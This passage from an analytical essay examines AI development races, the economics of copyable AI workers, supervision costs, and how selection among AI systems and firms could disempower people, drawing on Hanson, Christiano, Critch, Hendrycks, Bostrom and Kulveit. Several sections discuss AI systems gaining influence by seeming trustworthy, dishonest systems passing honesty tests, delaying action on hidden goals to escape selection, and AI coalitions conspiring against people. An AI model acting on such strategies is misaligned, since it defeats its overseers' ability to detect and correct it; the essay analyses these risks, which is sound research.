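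An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step became free, the total cost would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. The leader would have its spurt first and pull ahead, then stall while the follower had the same spurt and caught up. If the follower were four months behind, the leader's large advantage might last only about four months, and the leader would have to use it in that time to make it permanent.

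The advantage might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to speed up first on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A developer could be far ahead in those fields but have little extra ability to run a business or win a war.

### Gaps between developers, 2023 to 2026

Public rankings show close competition among developers. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to at least June 2026, and that the median stay was about seven weeks. The count overstates turnover between companies because some models replaced others from the same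 developer. For instance, OpenAI's o3-pro followed o3 in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models.

The lead kept changing hands in autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra topped the Epoch index in September with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Anthropic's model was still ahead on programming. On 28 October, Google claimed first place with Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, PYMNTS reported in *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini by mid-November, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November.

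Which company leads also depends on the test. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon first and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh for the week of 16 to 22 November on Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. A few days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test of high-value professional work in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). Three companies therefore led three rankings in the same month.

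The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 index points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

These figures make a permanent leader look unlikely at the current pace. A developer with a seven-week lead would be about 1.3 times as capable as its rival if capability doubled every four months, and about 3 times as capable if it doubled every month. However, the rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and when AI does the research, the lead that matters is the private one. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the major American laboratories as automating their research at the same time, which makes a large private lead less likely but doesn't rule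 it out.

### A larger prize and less time

If countries believe the winner will gain a decisive lead, the race can become more dangerous even if they are wrong. In the RAND example, where the gap between first and second place was 8, mutual restraint was stable only if the loss from a catastrophe exceeded 2. If countries expect the winner to dominate and the gap doubles to 16, that threshold rises to 4. If they also think a cautious country has no chance of beating a fast one, instead of one chance in four, the threshold rises to 8. A loss of 3, which was enough to support restraint in the original game, would not be enough in either case.

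Faster progress also means that developers give up more capability for each precaution they take. A developer that spends a month on testing gives up a 1.2-fold gain in capability if capability doubles every four months, and a twofold gain if it doubles monthly. Tests go out of date sooner too: with monthly doubling, the developer's newest system would be eight times as capable by the end of a three-month evaluation as the one being tested.

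The same months are likely to be among the most dangerous. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems that can fully build their own successors might make people more likely to lose control of AI, so securing and monitoring them would matter more. Cunningham and colleagues add that a sudden jump in capability leaves less time to put safeguards in place. AI can speed up safety research too, but perhaps not as much as capabilities research, because it is harder to check whether a system would behave well when nobody was watching than whether a program runs faster.

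Decisions by people and institutions would also lag behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a century of technological change in ten years to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If capability doubled every week, a safety board that met monthly would see four doublings between decisions.

Automation would make firms more willing to slow down only if it increased the danger faster than the profit from speed. With the earlier numbers for Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms do better by pacing than by racing once the hazard exceeds 5 per cent a year. If automation made development four times as fast but did not speed up safety research, this threshold would rise to 35 per cent, because each year of pacing would give up much more profit. If safety research also became four times as fast, the threshold would be 20 per cent. The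 hazard would probably rise as well, since a year of racing would take the firms much further beyond what safety research could handle.

A leader could use its lead for safety work by pausing until its rivals caught up. If its rivals kept their pace, a four-month lead would allow at most four months of extra work, whether that lead amounted to a factor of 2 or 16, and a seven-week lead would allow at most seven weeks. If the work took longer, the developer would need its rivals to slow down too or have to give up first place.

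## The economics of AI workers that can be copied

A developer with human-level AI can keep adding copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out the consequences of this for uploads, which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. He developed the idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls uploads ems. Nobody has built an upload, but much of the argument applies to any worker that its owner can copy.

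### Copying until the wage falls to cost

Hanson gives the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. A copy of her would already know contract law and could start work at once, whereas a human lawyer takes decades to raise and train. The copy would borrow money to buy its computer and repay the loan from its earnings. The original would agree to be copied if she thought the copy's life would be worth living on the income left after repayments.

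Suppose human lawyers earn $100,000 a year, the computer to run an upload costs $10,000 a year, and some uploads would be willing to live on another $20,000. Those uploads will keep making copies until the wage falls to about $30,000. Even if most uploads refuse to copy themselves, a few willing ones can fill the whole market, provided they don't agree to keep wages up.

In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, Hanson breaks the wage of an em, or brain emulation, into the cost of the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Training that costs $10 million adds $10,000 per copy if there are 1,000 copies, but only $10 per copy if there are a million. Workers with common skills would therefore cost little more than their hardware, and those with rare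 skills would cost more. Clever workers would also lose most of the extra pay they now earn, according to a passage from *The Age of Em* reproduced by Econlib, an economics website.

### Which conclusions need a human brain

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), notes that many of the book's arguments are analogies from people's behavior to that of their copies. He thinks Hanson exaggerates the difference between a world of ems and a world of other AI. Still, some of Hanson's predictions clearly depend on human psychology. For example, he predicts that uploads might lose the ability to learn after a few hundred years of experience, and that members of a large family of copies would try hard to be different from one another. An AI system built in another way might do neither.

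In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson derives the wage argument for any machine that can replace a human worker, whether or not it is based on a human brain, and whether it repays its own debts or belongs to an investor. Investors add machines until the yearly wage equals (*I* + *d*) × *P*, where *P* is the price of the computer, *I* is the interest rate they demand and *d* is the rate at which computer prices fall. The owner has to recover *d* as well as interest because the computer loses value as cheaper ones appear. If a computer costs $10,000, interest is 10 per cent and prices halve every two years (*d* is about 0.35), the wage is about $4,500 a year, falling to about $2,250 two years later. The formula leaves out electricity and wear.

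Company-owned AI systems could push wages lower than uploads would, because a company would not have to pay a system enough to make its life worth living. In the lawyer example, the wage would fall to about $10,000 instead of $30,000. The owners, not the workers, would decide how many copies to make, so wages would fall this far only if the owners competed with each other. A company with the only human-level AI could run fewer copies and charge more for each.

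### What happens to human pay

In Hanson's growth model, human wages rise while computers do only some jobs, because cheaper computing makes the remaining human work more valuable. Once machines can do every job, human wages fall as fast as computer prices. The exception is work that customers want a person to do, such as serving them in a restaurant.

Hanson's illustrative numbers give annual growth of 4.3 per cent before machine intelligence and 45 per cent after it, so world output doubles in 18 months instead of 16 years. If work that only people can do keeps a fifth of labour's former weight in production, output doubles in 27 months and human wages rise along with output. Hanson calls the estimates conservative, but in his model investors can build new machine workers instantly. He also cites his own extrapolation from economic history, in which the doubling time falls to one to two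 years around 2025, but that date has passed without any such change.

A shortage of factories and other physical capital could hold growth back. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that if AI labour grows much faster than physical capital, each extra worker adds less and wages crash. In a standard production formula where labour has a weight of 0.6 and physical capital 0.4, multiplying the workforce by 100 with the same factories raises output about 16-fold. The wage falls to 16 per cent of its original level, while factory owners earn 16 times as much. If the number of factories also rose 100-fold, the wage would return to its original level.

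### How many copies could run

The size of the first AI population depends on how much computing power the owner has and how much each copy uses. A common shortcut supposes that the developer runs the system on as much computing power as it used for training. The number of copies it could run for a year is then

training compute ÷ (operations per second per copy × 3.15 × 10⁷)

where 3.15 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. With 5 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute, a developer could run about 16,000 copies if each needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and about 1.6 million if each needs 10¹³. The higher rate comes from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who thought it more likely than not to be enough to match a human brain, given the right software. If the training took only 100 days, the same chips could run about 58,000 copies at once at that rate.

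Estimates vary far more than this. The online essay *Counting AGIs* uses several methods, which give these results for a system trained in 2030 with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations:

| Assumption about the cost of running a copy | Copies |
|---|---|
| Computation per word rises in proportion to training compute | about 8,000 |
| Output per chip falls as systems grow, but chips multiply | about 20 million |
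| Each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second | about 22 million |
| Computation per word stays the same | about 6 billion |

The brain-based estimate measures a worker by computation, while the others count about ten words per second as one worker. Most of the difference between the lowest and highest figures comes from disagreement about whether more capable systems will need more computation per word.

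Researchers also disagree about what counts as one AI worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, gives a central estimate of 7 million for tasks that AI could already do, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million people. But on software tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what takes a person eight hours, which reduces the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by the brain's gives only about 100,000.

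Counts of copies are also hard to compare because copies may work faster than people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects a developer to be able to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed could do the work of 10 million people, unless they had to wait for experiments or slower software. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives several hundred million copies, partly because it assumes a system developed in about 2036 with far more training compute. Running 300 million copies for a year, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would take about 19,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the first example.

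In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on one safety research project. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents worked for 800 hours in total, used about $18,000 of computing and closed 97 per cent of the performance gap they were working on. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. Each agent's computing cost about $22.50 an hour, less than many software engineers earn.

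### Who owns the chips, power and factories

An AI population can outgrow the computers its developer uses for training. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argues that a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid other customers for rented computing power, use the profits to rent more, and continue until its AI workers ran on most of the world's chips. If two companies had such systems, the chips would still run AI workers, but more of the profit would go to the chips' owners because the companies would bid against each other.

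A country that owned enough chips, power stations and factories might outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers this possibility and describes its conclusions as tentative. Once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can use its output to build more AI workers, which produce more output. Its growth rate may then rise as its economy grows. If it does, the larger economy's share of world output increases, much as a developer's lead in capability grows when AI progress accelerates.

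Forethought uses a formula in which the growth rate is proportional to output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output, and neither side trades with or copies the other. The formula eventually gives the leader infinite output, so it can't hold forever, but the leader's share rises well before then:

| Progress towards that point | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
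|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Half of the time | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% of the time | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% of the time | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. If all other countries trade freely with one another, they grow as one economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise its share to about 70 per cent, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies already have more than half. A bloc that cut off trade would lose essential supplies, such as chipmaking machines, but it might accept lower output for a few years, or perhaps only weeks, in return for lasting dominance.

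Forethought considers the spread of technology a stronger objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems' labour abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. AI systems might then direct German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots there. To stop this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought thinks this is most likely if a small group seized power, or if democratic allies extended their export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind.

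Copying keeps countries level only if it is fast enough. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* points out that a fixed delay in adopting AI means more lost output as growth accelerates. If output doubled every year, an economy two years behind an otherwise equal one would produce only a quarter as much. RAND compares two views of what happens to an early lead: either rivals imitate and invest until it disappears, or the leader uses it to restrict their ability to compete. A long enough delay could let a leader restrict its rivals even if they eventually obtained every invention.

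The leader could also claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that dominated the solar system could make a temporary lead permanent. But if countries claimed resources in proportion to their economies, the leader's share would stay the same instead of growing.

A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company that has a monopoly on advanced AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, and has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. Forethought expected a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI, but later judged it more plausible that a company could outgrow the world if rapid software progress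 came first.

These calculations leave out armed intervention. A country that foresaw becoming economically irrelevant would have the same reason to attack as one about to lose the development race. Its rival's factories would also be easier to find than a secret model. The leader would have to grow very fast, or make very credible promises, to outgrow its rivals without armed conflict.

### Supervision as a continuing cost

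In the development race, safety work mainly slows a developer down, which may make it lose. Once AI workers are widely used, safety also adds to their owner's costs for every hour they work, because someone has to check their output, watch for attempts to evade control and test each new version.

Suppose an AI worker costs $1 an hour to run. A careful owner spends another 10 cents an hour on supervision, while its rivals spend 2 cents. If competition lowers the price to the rivals' cost of $1.02, the careful owner loses 8 cents on every hour it sells, or about $700 million a year with a million copies running nonstop. It can cut supervision, lose money or sell fewer hours. If it has a monopoly or a special skill to sell, it can charge enough to cover the supervision.

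Human supervision becomes relatively more expensive as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a reviewer who earns $75 an hour can check 20 hours of an agent's work in one hour, which adds $3.75 to each agent-hour. At Anthropic's $22.50 per agent-hour, review adds 17 per cent to the cost. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, an agent-hour costs $2.25 and the review costs more than the work. Human review also comes to limit how fast work gets done. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Owners will therefore want AI systems to do the checking, but a copy of the worker may miss the same faults the worker missed.

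Each owner pays to supervise its own AI workers but shares some of the benefit with everyone else. Suppose ten equally large companies could each spend an extra $700 million a year on supervision. Each company's spending lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the catastrophe would cost the ten companies $2 trillion in total. The spending is worth $2 billion a year to the group but only $200 million to the company that pays, so no company will pay on its own. If all ten paid, each would gain $2 billion for its $700 million. This is a hazard externality like the one in the development race, but this one lasts as long as the AI workers exist.

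Like other safety work, supervision also benefits the company that pays for it, especially when a fault in one copy may affect millions. If the same spending prevented $600 million of the company's own losses, its total benefit would be $800 million and it would choose to pay. With only two equally large companies, each would bear half of the catastrophe's losses and would pay even without that private benefit. Having more owners therefore makes labour cheaper but, other things equal, gives each owner less reason to supervise it.

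### The case for peaceful competition

Hanson is optimistic that ownership, trade and law could handle a population of copied workers. A growing AI workforce increases total wealth, and people who own part of that wealth can gain even if their wages vanish. In his growth model, output doubles every 18 months and wages halve every two years once machines can do every job. Over 15 years, a $50,000 wage would shrink to under $300. Investment income of $500 a year would grow to about $500,000 a year for a person who kept the same share of the world's capital. Caplan thinks this makes Hanson's future comforting, since the robots would dominate people only in the sense that employees dominate shareholders.

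A person with no investments would get only the wage. Hanson recommends spreading savings across many assets before the change, and says governments would do better to tax uploads and compensate the people who lose out than to ban copying. He admits that political systems have often failed to reach such deals. He also warns that especially heavy taxes could make uploads resentful, so a government would have to raise enough to compensate everyone who had lost their wages without taxing uploads that heavily.

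Hanson compares a violent takeover by uploads to short people killing tall people in the night. Short people could do it if they acted together, but they have tall friends, and they know that another group might be next. Violence is more common between separate groups, such as neighbouring nations or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore wants uploads to live, trade and borrow under the same institutions as everyone else, and thinks it especially unwise to treat them as property. He extends the warning to any AI that could want to revolt.

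The comparison with short people doesn't yet fit because companies now own their AI systems, and an AI system with no property has nothing to lose if property rights collapse. Karnofsky objects that a balance of power among companies and governments would not protect people if AI systems from different companies cooperated with each other. Hanson's argument is stronger if AI systems have no wish to revolt or have something of their own to protect. Whether they could keep agreements with one another is a separate problem.

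In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answers the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that groups of ems (emulated human minds) with shared values would be more productive and could come to dominate. Such groups could delete and replace members freely, and even accept enormous losses in a war. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains more cheaply. For example, an em could agree before it is copied that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Workers who adapt to different jobs may also develop different values, and he expects these differences could be expensive to find and correct. If he is right, any owner who wanted to be sure that a large AI workforce still shared the owner's aims would face the same expense.

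Trade can keep the competition open and peaceful because it spreads both the gains and the technology. A leader that restricts trade to keep its advantage makes the competition less open and gives its rivals less reason to leave it alone. Courts would also have to protect the property of people who no longer contributed much to the economy against owners who had far more AI workers and could act much faster.

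Contracts between a company and its customers don't cover the risk that its workers impose on everyone else. A government could require all owners to supervise their AI workers to the same standard. In the earlier example, the price would rise from $1.02 an hour to $1.10, and the careful owner would no longer lose sales. But an owner in a country without the rule could still sell at $1.02, unless other countries refused to buy from it.

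## Selection among competing AI systems and the organisations that use them

Owners who supervise their AI workers less can charge less and grow faster, so careless practices could spread through the economy even if owners never copied each other. Several writers fear that this kind of selection could take influence away from people, or eliminate much of what they value, without any AI system or company seizing power.

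### The conditions for selection

Evolution by natural selection can happen without genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it: members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some types must spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three. They will differ because companies adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules. They will resemble their predecessors because developers reuse models, data and methods that worked. Some will spread faster because customers prefer them, rivals imitate them or owners find them hard to switch off.

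Organisations can also meet the conditions for selection. Firms differ in how much they leave to AI, keep most of their practices from year to year, and grow at different rates. Practices also spread by imitation. After Google's Chrome browser overtook Internet Explorer, Microsoft turned to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Even if the conditions for selection are met, selection may be weak and harmful traits may not spread. For example, selection will favour careful systems if customers prefer them.

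### Why the speed of growth matters

Suppose an economy contains two types of business, and the growth rate of the faster type is higher by *s* per year, continuously compounded. If the faster type starts with a share *p*, it is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as large as the other. That ratio grows by a factor of e^(*st*) in *t* years, so the two types are equal after ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*s* years. For a type that starts with 1 per cent of the economy, the logarithm is about 4.6:

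| Growth advantage per year | Share after 5 years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1.3% | 92 years |
| 20 percentage points | 2.7% | 23 years |
| 100 percentage points | 60% | 4.6 years |

A government that needed five years to pass a law would have plenty of time in the first case. In the last case, the faster type would already have most of the economy and probably a good deal of political influence. Even a type that began as one part in a million would reach half in about 14 years with an advantage of 100 points.

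Faster growth throughout the economy can also turn a small handicap into a large one. Suppose careful firms always grow 10 per cent more slowly than careless ones, and careless firms start with 1 per cent of the economy. If careless firms grow at 4 per cent a year, the gap is 0.4 points and they need about 1,150 years to reach half of the economy. If they grow at a continuously compounded rate of 300 per cent a year, or about 20-fold, the gap is 30 points and they need about 15 years.

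The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual AI-risk scenarios, identifies uninterrupted AI progress as an assumption these scenarios share. A war, a chip shortage or a change in the law could end or reverse the advantage. That is much more likely over 92 years than over five.

A type can also lose share without shrinking. If the slower type grew at 3 per cent a year and the faster one at 8, the slower type would be about 16 times its original size by the time the faster one caught up.

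### From lost values to lost influence

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) challenges the belief that evolution reliably leads to good outcomes. In one scenario, uploads hand over arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives to specialised software. Those who prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, and competitors gradually replace them. The result could be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious, but those who give up friendship, art and play for constant work outcompete the rest.

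People have kept these pleasures partly because human populations change slowly. Uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly, so a type that cared only about multiplying could spread before anyone adapted. Bostrom considered whether art and play might survive as hard-to-fake signals of ability, like a peacock's tail. He was sceptical, since an auditor might be able to verify ability with fewer resources. He argued only that nobody has good grounds to rule out either scenario, and did not predict that either would happen.

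*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how selection could begin during training, before AI systems compete for customers. Machine learning tries out many ways of acting and keeps those that score well. It is easier to score whether a system persuaded someone than whether it helped them find the truth. As AI improves, institutions could therefore become very good at meeting targets that no longer match what people want. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints.

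Christiano's second concern was that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well, because good performance is a way to gain influence. It could also gain influence by seeming trustworthy, if owners gave more power to systems that did. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Because training changes systems gradually, it might instil roughly the right aims before a system was capable of this strategy. If it didn't, many systems might stop cooperating at once during a war or another crisis, when people could no longer recover from the failure.

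In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) asked whether the harm from badly chosen targets would become permanent. People can correct a target when they see that it has gone wrong. Christiano expected this to work until the economy became too complex for people to correct without help from AI systems that were themselves pursuing measurable targets.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) moved the argument from single systems to networks of firms. In Critch's story, companies adopt AI software that does the work of managers, and companies without it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and other industries trade with one another until their network, which Critch calls a production web, needs nothing from outside. They sell people cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. By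 the time people agree that the companies' goals threaten them, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines do not.

Critch told several versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in one and after them in another, and banks either fall behind or automate themselves. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever takes the next step, so shutting down or repairing one company's AI would not be enough. Critch wanted to reduce the competitive pressure as well as build systems that care about people.

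However, a company whose AI served its shareholders faithfully could be just as fast and automated, so competition alone does not explain why the network comes to harm people. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are an opaque product of training, which suggests that faulty objectives are partly to blame. The harm could also occur without faulty objectives if it were a hazard externality, with each company serving its own shareholders well while adding to pollution that harms everyone.

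Hendrycks, who later co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, went further than earlier writers in predicting which traits would spread. He compared an AI agent with the rule "don't break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will sometimes do better. He also argued that the ways evolution produces cooperation would not protect people. Animals help others that can return the favour, but people might have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help relatives and members of their own group, but AI systems would have more in common with one another than with people.

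Hendrycks relied mainly on analogies with animals and companies, which show that deception can benefit the deceiver but not how often it would benefit an AI system. Customer demand and legal liability encourage firms to do some safety work, and would also put a firm at a disadvantage if its AI agents broke the law.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose influence even if AI systems did as they were told. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. About 60 per cent of American output goes to labour, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that could replace all of them with AI would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. It would also have less to fear from a revolt, since automated security forces would not refuse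 orders.

Other institutions might not be able to correct the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing control of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

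Unlike the other four arguments, this one can draw on evidence from existing states. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison may understate the danger because oil states still need people to run them. But Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth, so losing the need for taxpayers doesn't always destroy institutions that were strong beforehand.

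### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of selection often combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that people will lose their share of wealth and influence, that AI systems will acquire selfish aims, and that competition will eliminate what makes life worthwhile.

Machine labour only has to be good enough and cheaper than human labour for people to lose their share of income from work. They are less certain to lose their wealth, since they could own the machines, as Hanson recommends. As a precedent against relying on ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution.

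Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Translation software that puts translators out of work can be selfish in this sense. Selection favours such behaviour almost by definition, because the types that spread are those that are good at spreading. But it doesn't follow that AI systems will want to survive or gain power. That would require deception or power-seeking to help systems spread, and owners to be unable to detect and remove it. Researchers can test this on a small scale by making AI agents compete.

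The claim about value depends partly on what replaces people. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. If conscious AI systems with good lives replaced people, people would have lost everything, but the world would still contain much of value. Value could also disappear without a conflict between people and machines, as in Bostrom's example of uploads that begin as human minds and give themselves up by outsourcing one function at a time. The claim about value is the hardest to assess, because nobody knows which AI systems would be conscious or whether enjoyment would be useful in their economy.

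The claims also require different remedies. Giving everyone shares in AI companies could preserve people's income but would not stop AI systems from acquiring selfish aims. Better training could give every system good aims and still leave people with little influence. Neither measure would stop competition from rewarding constant work.

### Developers choose what to copy

Companies decide which AI systems to build and copy, so AI development may be less like evolution in the wild than like dog breeding, where breeders can make each generation gentler than the last. The Price equation, a general formula for evolution, shows how this could work by dividing the change in a population's average trait into the effect of some types spreading faster than others and the effect of changes from one version to the next. If the faster spread of careless systems lowers average care by 2 points a year,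 but developers' improvements raise it by 3, average care rises by 1 point a year.

However, developers can improve only what they can detect. Hendrycks cites Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to reduce emissions during official tests and pollute more on the road. If a developer discards every system that fails an honesty test, it keeps the honest systems and any dishonest ones that pass. It may find some of these dishonest systems by examining how they work internally, but Hendrycks doubts that any single method would catch them all.

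Selection also acts on developers. If careful developers grow more slowly, careless ones will produce a larger share of AI systems, even if every developer gets exactly the system it wants. This effect should be fairly weak while a few companies build the leading models, because a few decisions by managers or governments can outweigh small differences in growth. It would be stronger if thousands of owners could modify and copy human-level systems.

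### Exact copying and stable goals

Living things evolve partly because their genes are sometimes copied with errors. Bostrom noted that error-correcting codes could make such errors negligible in software, and that designers could encrypt a system's controls so that almost any random change would stop it working. These measures would keep a careful type of AI from turning into a careless one by accident.

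Even if AI systems are copied exactly, new types can appear because the systems learn, gain abilities and combine with one another. Preventing all such change would require banning most experiments and improvements, and Bostrom thought that a society frozen in this way would be undesirable in itself. Exact copying also doesn't help if a fast-growing, careless type already exists, because every copy keeps the trait that made the type successful, which makes selection more reliable.

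A capable AI system might also deliberately protect its goals from selection by waiting to act on them. Suppose two groups of AI systems start out equal in size. One reinvests everything and grows at 100 per cent a year, continuously compounded. The other cares about people and spends a tenth of its growth on them, so it grows at 90 per cent. After ten years the second group has only 27 per cent of the total. If it instead reinvested everything until the competition was over, it would keep its half and could spend on people later.

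People would get nothing from the generous group while they waited, and the competition might never end. The systems would also have to keep their goals throughout. Bostrom suggested a safety pact in which a mind, before changing itself, gives trusted agents, perhaps including a copy of itself, the power to reverse changes it would not have approved. If some minds still lost their original values, an equal number would have to change in the other direction to keep the balance.

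Stable goals help only if they are good, since a system can protect a harmful goal by the same methods. They also don't address the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people could lose influence even if every AI system kept the goals its owner gave it.

### Taxing or banning the faster type

Governments can change which type of firm grows faster. If careless firms grow at 100 per cent a year and careful ones at 95, a tax that reduces the growth of careless firms by 6 percentage points lets careful firms grow 1 point faster. Bostrom preferred taxes and subsidies to a ban on outsourcing, because firms could still outsource the tasks where outsourcing was most useful. Regulation can also coexist with competition. Hendrycks cites American aviation, where a regulator must approve new aircraft before they enter service and deaths on commercial flights fell by 95 per cent in twenty years.

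AI companies, unlike airlines, might be able to avoid a regulator by moving to another country and growing 20-fold a year. Bostrom argued that only a singleton could control evolution for long. A country that held back its most productive firms would lose ground to countries that didn't, and it might abandon the policy as soon as it foresaw this. Kulveit and colleagues similarly regard limits on AI as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and if only some countries adopt it, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence.

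A coalition could resist this pressure for some time without including every country. If it had 90 per cent of the world economy and its rules made it grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly than outsiders, the outsiders would need about 44 years to match it. With a gap of 100 points, they would need just over two years. The coalition could use that time to deny outsiders chips and trade, which would slow their growth. If it held them back permanently, it would be close to what Bostrom meant by a singleton, since he counted a stable alliance of leading powers as one. He warned that a singleton could become a permanent, worldwide tyranny.

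Hendrycks proposed that AI systems could join a coalition with people to restrain any system that sought too much power. He called it an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state to which people give up power in exchange for protection. It would work only if no member were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if the AI members conspired against people. Bostrom thought advanced minds might commit themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan them. Less competitive types could then bargain for lasting protection while they still had something to offer.

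## Whether AI systems could make agreements that hold

A coalition can restrain its fastest-growing members only if they keep their agreements. Human-level AI systems might negotiate more skilfully than people, but skill alone may not keep the peace, because rivals sometimes fight even when both know a deal would leave them better off.

### Why rational rivals fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders fight instead of settling, when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. In an invented example, A and B dispute something worth 100. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is therefore worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. The lack of a world government doesn't explain why they fail to agree on such a division.

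A side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent, so war is worth 70 to it. B doesn't know this and offers 55. A could announce the weapon, but B may not believe the claim, because A would have made it even without the weapon. A demonstration might convince B but also show B how to counter the weapon.

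A deal can also fail because one side would later gain by breaking it. Suppose the prize yields 10 a year for ten years, each side would lose 10 in a war whoever won, and A's chance of winning will fall from 60 per cent this year to 20 per cent next year. B could promise A 55 in total, which both would prefer to war now. But next year B could expect 62 from fighting over the remaining 90, so it would leave A no more than 28. Even if A took all of this year's 10, it would end up with at most 38. A can expect 50 from attacking now, so it attacks. Fearon attributes preventive war to this commitment problem, not to the growth in B's power by itself.

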